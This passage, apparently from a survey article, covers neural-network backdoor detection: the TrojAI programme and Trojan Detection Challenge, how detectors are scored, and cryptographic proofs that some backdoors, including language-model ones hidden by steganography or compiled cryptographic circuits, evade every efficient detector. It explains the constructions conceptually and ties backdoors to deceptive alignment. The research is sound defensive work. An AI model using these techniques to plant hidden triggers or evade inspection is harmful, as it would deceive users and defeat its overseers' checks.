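# Detecting backdoors in neural networks: impossibility theorems and practical results

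## The detection problem and how success is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program handles example data well. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves much like an ordinary one. The target output is what the attacker wants the network to produce when the trigger is present. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

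The usual example is the stop sign in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which put a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs in the training data and relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on the unaltered data. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it stuck to it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests this network on ordinary photographs sees accuracy fall by only 0.7 percentage points and has no reason to suspect a backdoor, because none of the test photographs contains a yellow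 square.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes language models whose trigger is a fixed word or phrase in the user's request. When the trigger is present, the model still answers the question correctly, but then drifts into an advertisement for a fictional product. The models also generated advertisements that were fitted to the user's question and went beyond those in their training data.

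A trigger can also be something that already exists in the world, provided it is rare. The programme page for IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has altered it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Sabotage is one reason to care about backdoors. Another, given in the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, is that a backdoored model resembles an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later.

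Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade every efficient detector, while entrants in public contests have written detectors that identify most of the backdoored models they are tested on. Much of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the two groups define detection differently.

### Five different tasks

Model-level detection means deciding whether a given network contains a backdoor, without seeing any triggered input. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from inspecting individual inputs or a training dataset. A company faces this problem when it has downloaded a model and must decide whether to install it.

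Flagging a triggered input happens later, when the system is running. The defender has the suspect network and one particular input, such as the photograph of the sign with the Post-it, and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has only the model.

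Reconstructing the trigger rule means recovering the condition that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, such as "a yellow square of roughly this size on a stop sign". Reese and colleagues describe triggers with narrow rules, which worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. For example, a red polygon changed the output, but the same polygon in blue had no effect.

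Eliciting one trigger requires much less, only a single input that activates the backdoor. A single photograph does not show whether the colour, shape or position of the sticker activated it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) construct a backdoor for which an observer can request triggered versions of any inputs and still cannot produce a new one without help. An input that makes the network misbehave also does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Clean networks fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, and some have natural trojans, which are weaknesses that act like backdoors.

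The last task is removing the backdoor behaviour, which a defender can attempt without detecting anything first. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of each input. Under certain smoothness conditions, this cancels any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, but the defender never learns whether there was one. Detecting a backdoor also doesn't ensure that the defender can remove it completely. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, even when the defender knows about the backdoor.

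A result about one task may not hold for another. In the 2022 contest that Mazeika and colleagues organised, the best detectors identified backdoored networks almost perfectly, but the best reconstruction of the trigger's location and shape scored 28% on a standard measure of overlap with the true trigger.

### What the detector and the attacker can touch

A detector with black-box access can only submit inputs to the network and read the outputs, while one with white-box access also receives the architecture and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that they use both terms for the detector's power. Other authors use them for the attacker's, and Reese and colleagues at one point write "white-box" for an attacker who can manipulate the training data. An impossibility proof is much stronger if it holds under white-box access, since reading the weights is the most a buyer could hope for.

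In practice, defenders usually also have a reference set of networks already labelled clean or backdoored, which they can use to train or calibrate a detector. The size of this set varies widely. TrojAI's first image round, in June 2020, included 1,000 labelled networks, while a language-model round in April 2024 included 12. The labelled networks help the defender a great deal when they come from the same attack procedure as the networks under test, as they typically do in a contest.

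Labelled networks do not help a detector find a backdoor that has been proven undetectable. A detector that knows the attacker's procedure and has data from the same source can make its own labelled networks by running both the honest and the malicious training, and the proofs also cover such detectors.

Studies differ just as much in the installation channel, the attacker's route into the model. Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to add mislabelled training data, change the training settings or set weights by hand, though their experiments rely mainly on mislabelled data. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker replace the model's function with any other from the same class, provided the two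 functions almost always agree.

### The public tests

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, presented TrojAI to prospective bidders on 26 February 2019 and published its call for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. A 2022 extension added more kinds of AI model and expanded the programme from detecting backdoors to removing them as well. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026. Throughout, the programme focused mainly on model-level detection after training, on the reasoning that many organisations get models from vendors or public repositories and never see how they were trained.

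Teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International wrote the detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the test server. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) introduces the exercise with the same stop sign and yellow square. For each round, the test team built clean and backdoored networks for one kind of task. It published a training set and kept a test set private, along with a further holdout set in most rounds. Teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on machines cut off from the internet. The scores went onto a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter.

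Keeping the test networks secret prevented anyone from solving them by hand. The holdout set guarded against teams using their resubmissions, allowed about every twelve hours, to climb the leaderboard by trial and error without learning anything general. The test team also tried to make its networks accurate and robust to adversarial examples, so that a detector could not score well just by spotting badly trained ones. This only partly worked, and Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a major issue throughout. The test team built 19,264 networks in total, about half of them backdoored. The smallest were malware classifiers with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

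The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants in its detection track received labelled networks and had to score unlabelled ones, while entrants in other tracks had to identify the target output or the location and shape of the trigger. In an attack track, entrants trained backdoored networks to evade a set of known detectors. In a final round, the detection teams faced networks that the organisers had built with one of the best evasion methods. A second edition in 2023 covered large language models.

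### Scores

A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network produces the target output. For the yellow square it was 90.3%. The NeurIPS organisers required more than 97% from attacking entrants. Without a minimum, an entrant could escape detection by planting a backdoor that rarely works.

TrojAI scored removal with a quantity it called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

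A repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 20% and lowers ordinary accuracy from 90% to 81% therefore scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor penalizes lost accuracy, because a repair could otherwise score well by removing the backdoor and ruining the network.

The most common metric for model-level detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It depends only on the order of the detector's scores, and equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

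Cross-entropy loss also depends on the scores themselves, which it treats as probabilities. If a detector assigns probability *p* to "backdoored", its loss on that network is −ln *p* when the network is backdoored and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The final figure is the average over all networks, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The two measures can conflict completely, as an invented example with four networks shows.

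| Network | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | clean | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 3 | backdoored | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 4 | backdoored | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy | | 1.22 | 0.43 |

Detector A ranks the networks perfectly but is badly calibrated. It gives both clean networks a probability of at least 90% of being backdoored, and its loss is worse than that of constant guessing. Detector B puts one pair in the wrong order but has about a third of A's loss. A user who flags everything above 0.5 would reject all four networks when using A. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would make A classify all four correctly, but the user would need labelled networks similar to the ones under test to know that 0.95 is the right threshold.

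Milder versions of this happen in practice. *Cassandra* (2020) reproduces the TrojAI leaderboard from 10 June 2020, where one entry had a better AUROC than another (0.9575 versus 0.9320) but a worse loss (0.3149 versus 0.2891).

TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Its goal, according to *TOP* (2021), was (ln 2)/2, about 0.347, which is half the loss from always guessing 0.5. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls cross-entropy the strictly harder measure, because it captures calibration as well as accuracy. But Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a good deal of time on calibration and clipped their probabilities away from 0 and 1, because assigning a backdoor probability of 1.0 to a single clean network makes the loss infinite. The programme eventually made AUROC its main score.

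That was a sensible way to compare methods, but the main reported figure didn't depend on a threshold, and anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) reports AUROC to show how well its measure separates backdoored networks from clean ones, then fixes a threshold and counts the backdoored networks it misses and the clean ones it wrongly flags.

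The proportion of backdoored networks also matters, because it changes the share of flags that are false alarms but not the AUROC. About half the networks in TrojAI and in the NeurIPS detection track had backdoors. If only one downloaded model in a thousand had one, a detector that catches 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 99 backdoored models and 999 clean ones among 100,000. About nine flags in ten would be false alarms.

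### What a theorem shows and what a contest shows

The proofs of undetectability rest on cryptographic hardness assumptions, which are claims that no fast algorithm solves a certain problem. One such problem is to find the shortest distance between any two points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, given a description of the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but every known method becomes impractically slow in high dimensions. Nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist, but researchers have long searched for one without success, and cryptographers trust the assumption enough to base on it the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Some proofs need only the more general assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

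The argument then runs by reduction. The researchers show that anyone with an efficient detector for their backdoor could use it to solve the hard problem quickly, so whoever believes the problem is hard must also believe that no such detector exists. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter *n*. "Undetectable" means that for every efficient detector *D*,

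| Pr[*D* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*D* flags a clean model] | ≤ negl(*n*),

where negl(*n*) stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or one over any other polynomial. This describes what happens as *n* grows. It does not by itself put a number on the difficulty for a network of one particular size.

Set side by side, the two kinds of result have different logical forms:

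- Theorem: there is an attack such that, for every efficient detector, the detector fails.
- Contest: for this fixed family of attacks, there is a detector that succeeds.

Both can be true because the theorem's attack is of a different kind from those in the contest, whose organisers installed their backdoors mainly by training on triggered examples with altered labels. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by corrupting the training data would not be undetectable, given the statistical defences that already exist.

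It also matters whether the attack or the detector is chosen first. The TrojAI test team fixed its attacks first, and the detector teams then worked against them using labelled samples. The theorem's attack has to withstand every efficient detector that anyone might write afterwards. To be fully reassured, a defender would need a third kind of result, showing that one detector works against every attack. Christiano and colleagues define defendability this way, with an attacker who knows the detection strategy in advance, but their definition concerns flagging triggered inputs and requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly drawn trigger.

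A contest cannot establish that third form because it tests only the attacks that someone thought to include. When Mazeika and colleagues presented their contest, they wrote that experiments had not yet settled whether backdoors are easy or hard to detect. The theorem proves that an undetectable backdoor exists, but it does not establish how often a real attacker or an ordinary training run would produce one.

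## Backdoors proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce two kinds of undetectable backdoor with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier does well on every past application the bank tries. But the company has a secret method for changing a few trivial digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. It sells this service to applicants. The first kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, but it is undetectable only if the bank cannot look inside. The second remains undetectable even if the bank reads every weight, but it requires an unusual kind of network.

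In both cases, an honest training procedure takes data and returns a classifier, while a malicious one takes the same data and returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input *x* into a nearby input *x′* that the backdoored classifier labels the opposite way. If no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart, the backdoored one must be almost exactly as accurate as the honest one. A backdoor is always undetectable relative to a particular honest procedure, and choosing a convenient procedure can make a proof much easier.

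### A signature check attached to any classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simplified version of the first backdoor. The attacker divides an input's numbers into *n* groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An added subnetwork checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all *n* groups match, the network returns the answer the attacker encoded in the sign of one reserved number. Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's answer.

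An attacker who knows the bits can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, plus the reserved number. With *n* = 128, the attacker changes at most 129 numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this alters fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Someone who doesn't know the bits has a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ of passing with any given input. Suppose a tester submits 2⁶⁰ queries, which would take about 36,500 years at a million queries per second. The probability that at least one of them passes is at most

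2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸,

or about one in 3 × 10²⁰. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help. Until one of them passes, every answer is exactly what the original classifier would have given, so a failed query rules out one guess and reveals nothing else about the secret.

The simplified version has two flaws. Anyone who inspects the network can find the secret bits, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work them out. A digital signature scheme fixes the second flaw completely and the first in part. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a short tag, called a signature, for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check that a signature belongs to a message, but without the signing key they cannot produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

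The attacker builds only the verification key into the network and treats each input as three parts: the bulk of the input *w*, one bit *y* for the desired answer, and a slot *σ* for a signature. If *h* is the original classifier, the backdoored one computes

- the answer encoded by *y*, if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*);
- *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature into the slot. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. An efficient detector could therefore be used to forge signatures efficiently. The query estimate also applies here. At 128-bit security, the best known forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so an attempt with 2⁶⁰ steps succeeds with a probability of roughly 2⁻⁶⁸.

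The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, and it applies to any classifier whose input is long enough to hold a signature. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that a customer who has bought doctored applications cannot use them to create new ones.

But the guarantee applies only to testers who are limited to submitting queries. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature verification step from someone who reads the network, and they acknowledge that such a reader may be able to detect it, since an honest loan classifier does not need to verify signatures. They show that one lattice-based signature check fits into a four-layer network of threshold units and sine waves, so adding it to a deeper network does not increase the depth. They think the result looks more like an ordinary trained network, but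 they could not prove it.

A reader who finds the check knows that there is a backdoor but cannot produce an input that activates it, because the weights contain the verification key but not the signing key. Finding the check is enough for a bank deciding whether to accept the classifier, but not for anyone who wants to demonstrate the misbehaviour or collect triggered examples to train the backdoor out of the network.

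Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into an equivalent one that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves unchanged. The attacker runs three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Slightly changing any single weight affects at most one of the three votes, so it never changes the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to small changes in that weight, so here it makes no adjustments. This trick too is aimed at a buyer who doesn't look inside the network, where the three identical copies would presumably be noticeable.

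### Tampering with the random draws

The second kind of backdoor must stay hidden from a buyer who inspects the entire model, so the attacker cannot add new components. Goldwasser and colleagues use a learning method that draws many of its weights at random and never adjusts them, and the attacker replaces only those random weights.

The method is called random Fourier features. Its network has one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input by a list of random weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a cosine wave. Training then decides only how much each unit counts towards the final answer:

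*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) )

Here *g*ᵢ is the list of random weights for unit *i*, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The weighted sum of the input is ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩, *b*ᵢ is a random shift, and *w*ᵢ is the trained weight.

The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 1/2, 3/2 or −5/2. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to the input. Every weighted sum then moves by almost exactly a half-integer, which shifts every cosine by half a cycle and so negates it. Suppose three units output 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, with trained weights 1, 2 and 1. The total is 0.7, so the answer is positive. Adding *s* changes the outputs to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, so the total becomes −0.7 and the answer is negative. This works for any trained weights, provided the total is not too close to zero, which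 the proof assumes.

The proof must still show that nobody can recognise the tampered draws. Along the direction of *s*, the tampered vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced slices, and in every direction perpendicular to *s* they follow an ordinary bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew *s* would see the slices at once, but anyone else has to search for that direction in a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers.

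The assumption that this search is hard comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a random Gaussian vector and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. In one case *z* is pure noise. In the other,

*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *s* is a secret direction, γ a scale factor, *e* a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must say which case it is. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that, for suitable γ and *e*, this is at least as hard as an approximate form of the shortest-distance problem in lattices. The pancakes come out of the second case almost directly: keep only the vectors *y* whose *z* is near 1/2, and their products with γ*s* are all close to half-integers.

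The proof of undetectability is then by contradiction. Suppose someone has an efficient detector for backdoored networks and receives a batch of vectors that are either ordinary Gaussian draws or pancakes. They can use the vectors as the hidden layer, train the output weights as usual, and run the detector on the finished network. The network is backdoored exactly when the vectors are pancakes, so the detector's output identifies the vectors, which no efficient method can do under the assumption. The argument still holds if the detector receives the training data and the random numbers along with the weights.

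The method used to train the output weights makes no difference, even if it is designed to resist adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude more broadly that inspecting a finished classifier could not establish that it is robust. If a training method guarantees that a classifier has no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier with an adversarial example next to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish the two.

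This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version does not. The trigger is always the same vector *s*, so anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker's change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The attacker can make the trigger small by changing only about *d*^ε of the input's *d* numbers, for any fixed ε above zero. If the input has a million numbers and ε = 1/3, the attacker changes about 100 of them, but the hidden problem then also has only 100 dimensions. The asymptotic proof still holds, but for a network of fixed size, detection may be much easier in 100 dimensions than in a million.

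A more serious doubt is whether the key gives its owner any advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the key's owner can change an input far less than is needed to make a naturally occurring adversarial example. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently do better than its owner, and credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If they are right, an outsider could match the hidden power over the loan classifier that the company in the story has, without knowing any secret. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering is unaffected.

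A variant of the same idea uses ReLU units, which output their incoming sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages the outputs of one hidden layer of these units and compares the average with a threshold. The average output of a unit is about 0.4 times the spread of its incoming sum. The attacker draws the random weights with slightly more variance along one secret direction that involves only a few of the input's numbers. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the spread, which pushes the average over the threshold. The backdoor can turn a "no" into a "yes", but not the reverse.

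Detecting the extra variance is the sparse PCA problem (principal component analysis with a sparse hidden component). Its assumed hardness comes from the planted clique problem, which is to determine whether someone has planted a group of fully interconnected points in a large random network. Computer scientists know of no efficient method when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch for this variant.

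Both white-box constructions apply only to a narrow class of neural networks, those with a single hidden layer that training does not change. In the simplest ReLU version, training sets only the threshold. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, starting from random values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting values could survive such training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts the cosine version into practice but stays within the same narrow class of models.

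### Obfuscated networks and language models

A signature check can backdoor any classifier, but anyone who inspects the network can see it. Obfuscating the whole network could hide the check. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that given two programs of equal size that behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one was the original. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this approach but thought the guarantee too weak to give white-box undetectability by itself, because a clean network and a backdoored one behave differently on triggered inputs.

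Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use obfuscation to hide a backdoor in a setting where honest companies also obfuscate their networks. An honest company trains a network in any way it likes, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network. The researchers prove that an attacker can produce a backdoored network that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest one, even with access to the weights, and that nobody can replicate the backdoor from examples. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for both.

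They justify the changed baseline by pointing out that companies have good reasons to obfuscate networks, since weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. This is a fair point, but a bank that accepts an obfuscated network has already accepted that it will not be able to understand it. If the bank insists on the network as it came out of training, the theorem no longer applies, and an obfuscated network would be immediately recognizable. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe the construction as far from practical and its honest models as contrived, since even these have to contain obfuscated circuits.

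An attacker can hide a signature in the low-order digits of a photograph or a bank record, but changing any character of a sentence is visible. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside innocent-looking text. Their backdoor also assumes the existence of a steganographic function that can do this for prompts. The aim is again to prevent any efficient algorithm with access to the weights from detecting that the backdoor exists.

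Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, hide a backdoor's trigger but not necessarily its presence. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), they compile cryptographic functions into modules of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. If the built-in cryptographic function is hard to break, no polynomial-time adversary without the secret can elicit the backdoored behaviour, even with full access to the weights. The construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

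This is close to what the signature check already provided for classifiers. People often test language models by trying many prompts and checking whether any produces bad behaviour. That test would almost certainly miss such a backdoor, however long it ran and even if the tester used the weights to guide the search. Looking for unexplained mechanisms in the weights would be more likely to find it.

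### Proofs for deeper networks

Two constructions from 2026 come closer to the networks people use, and each pays for it in a different way.

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in networks of any depth under three conditions. The first layer must be a matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses *n* inputs to *m* outputs, and training must not change it. The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that small input changes never produce very large output changes and large input changes never produce very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker changes only how the first layer is drawn, so that it maps one secret vector to nearly zero. Adding that vector to any input gives a very different input for which the network produces almost the same output.

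This backdoor lets the attacker make two distant inputs collide, for instance so that a forbidden item passes for a permitted one, but unlike the loan backdoor, it does not let the attacker choose a label. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the key gives its holder a real advantage, a proof the cosine construction lacked. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find collisions nearly as close, and the gap grows exponentially with the compression ratio *n*/*m*.

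Their undetectability guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. It is weaker in another respect, because it limits the detector's advantage only to about √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor, and they show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of that order. For a layer that compresses a hundredfold, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a detector facing an even mix of clean and backdoored networks would then be right about 55% of the time. This accuracy is too low to be useful for screening, but the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

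In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who modifies image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, after normal training. The attacker edits the fully connected layers at the end of the network to hide a sparse signal under Gaussian noise. They prove that distinguishing the edited network from a clean reference is as hard as sparse PCA. Of all these results, this one covers models most similar to the classifiers in a public repository.

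The difficulty is that the clean reference is the trained network with random noise added to its weights, not the trained network itself or what the training procedure would typically produce. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that, under a condition on the original network's confidence, the noisy copy assigns every input the same label as the original, so any sound detector must pass it. A detector that cannot distinguish the backdoored network from the noisy copy must misclassify one of them.

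That argument holds for a detector that has to be right about every network anyone could construct. The proof does not rule out a less general detector that a repository could use. If honest suppliers do not add noise to their weights, the detector can flag the noise itself, and it will raise false alarms only on networks that almost nobody uploads.

The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for the deeper ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, equivalent to about 56% correct on an even mix of clean and backdoored networks. The backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy reference labels everything as the original does, it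 loses no accuracy, so a buyer who knew the original accuracy could expose the larger losses with a simple accuracy test. These losses do not refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as the layers become ever wider, but they are a reason not to apply its guarantee directly to networks of the size tested.

The original definition compares a backdoored network with what honest training would have produced. Neither 2026 construction meets that definition for an ordinarily trained network. Bogdanov and colleagues keep the comparison but freeze the first layer, while Choudhary and colleagues accept an ordinarily trained network but use a different comparison.

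### How much of outsourced training the proofs cover

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists six routes by which a trigger's rule can reach a model: the labels of poisoned data, training inputs optimised for the purpose, the randomness of training, direct changes to the weights, a secret supplied when the model runs, or an outside service. The constructions above use only two of these, randomness and direct changes to the weights or the network.

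| Result | Installation channel | Detector's access | Property proved | Model class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Direct edit: a check added to the finished model | Black-box | Undetectable by queries; non-replicable | Any classifier with a long enough input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectable relative to honest training; one example reveals the key | One hidden layer of random Fourier features |
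| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectable relative to honest training; changes answers in one direction | One hidden layer of random ReLU units |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Direct edit, then obfuscation | White-box | Undetectable relative to honest obfuscated models; non-replicable | Obfuscated networks; an extension to language models assumes a steganographic function |
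| Draguns and colleagues | Direct weight edit | White-box | Nobody can efficiently elicit the behaviour; existence not fully hidden | Transformer language models with compiled cryptographic modules |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Training randomness | White-box, unlimited computation | Detector's advantage at most about √(*m*/*n*); key gives collisions, not chosen labels | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers |
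| Choudhary and colleagues | Direct weight edit | White-box | Undetectable relative to noisy copies of a clean model | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers |

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their findings as "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". This claim is better supported than their further claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

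If a bank can only submit applications and read the answers, no efficient test, including any invented in the future, can detect a backdoor that uses a signature check. Such a backdoor can be added to any classifier, and the proof needs only a very mild cryptographic assumption. Many buyers are in the bank's position because they rent access to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. Testing alone cannot assure them that a supplier has not planted this kind of backdoor.

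The table contains no general impossibility result for a bank that receives the weights. Each white-box row has a condition that the bank could refuse to accept: a hidden layer that nobody trained, an obfuscated product, or noise in the weights. An attacker might well be able to hide a backdoor in an ordinary deep network from every efficient detector that reads the weights, and the steady widening of the model classes since 2022 is some evidence for that, but no paper in the table proves it. Still, a clean result from a white-box detector does not prove that a network has no backdoor, because there are at least some networks on which every such detector fails.

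The way a backdoor is installed also suggests how to hold the company accountable without inspecting the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the company prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. This proof would expose an added signature check, since honest training does not produce one. It would not by itself catch tampered random numbers, because the company could still have followed the procedure exactly. The bank would also have to supply the numbers itself, demand proof that the company drew them properly, or obtain them from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Combined with the training proof, any of these measures would prevent the backdoors in the cosine and ReLU networks.

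Proofs of this kind currently require far more computation from the company than the training itself. They also work only if the bank knows which training procedure it wants. That condition suits a company that rents out computers, but not one hired for its expertise in designing the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case open, though it is the usual one when a bank buys a classifier because it cannot build one.

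The table's second column does not include poisoned labels, the main method in the public contests. Kaneko argues that they are absent because an attacker who can teach a network a trigger rule through labelled examples has shown that the rule can be learned from examples.

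## When defence or reconstruction is provably possible

Kaneko's argument relies on the attacker and the defender both being able to learn a rule from examples. Christiano and colleagues had already based a defence on that ability. Their attacker is stronger than Kaneko's because he is not limited to manipulating training data, and their defender has to recognise a trigger when one arrives.

### A game with a random trigger

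The game concerns a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all the functions that networks of a given size can compute. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, and it may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
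4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *g* with the trigger *t*. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the whole function and draw random inputs from the distribution. The labels on these inputs come from the function the defender was given, so a defender who holds *g* gets no labels from *f*. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker, compared with a probability of one half for random guessing.

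Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could also swap the roles of *f* and *g*, and the defender could not tell which was the original. The order of the steps matters too. Take the class of functions that answer yes on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker could pick *f* after seeing *t*, he would choose an *f* that answers yes only on *t* and a *g* that answers yes only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that answers yes on one random input, along with a second, unrelated input, and could only guess. In the actual game the attacker commits to *f* first, so *f* almost certainly answers no on the random *t*. Then *g* has to be the function that answers yes only on *t*, and the defender rejects any input that gets a yes.

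Real attackers usually choose their own triggers. Gu and colleagues, for example, chose a yellow square. The guarantee covers such attackers only if their method would have worked just as well for an input drawn at random.

### How rare the trigger must be

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes and no to them, some function in the class gives those answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, the functions that return yes for every number above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer for a single number, but none of them returns yes for 3 and no for 5.

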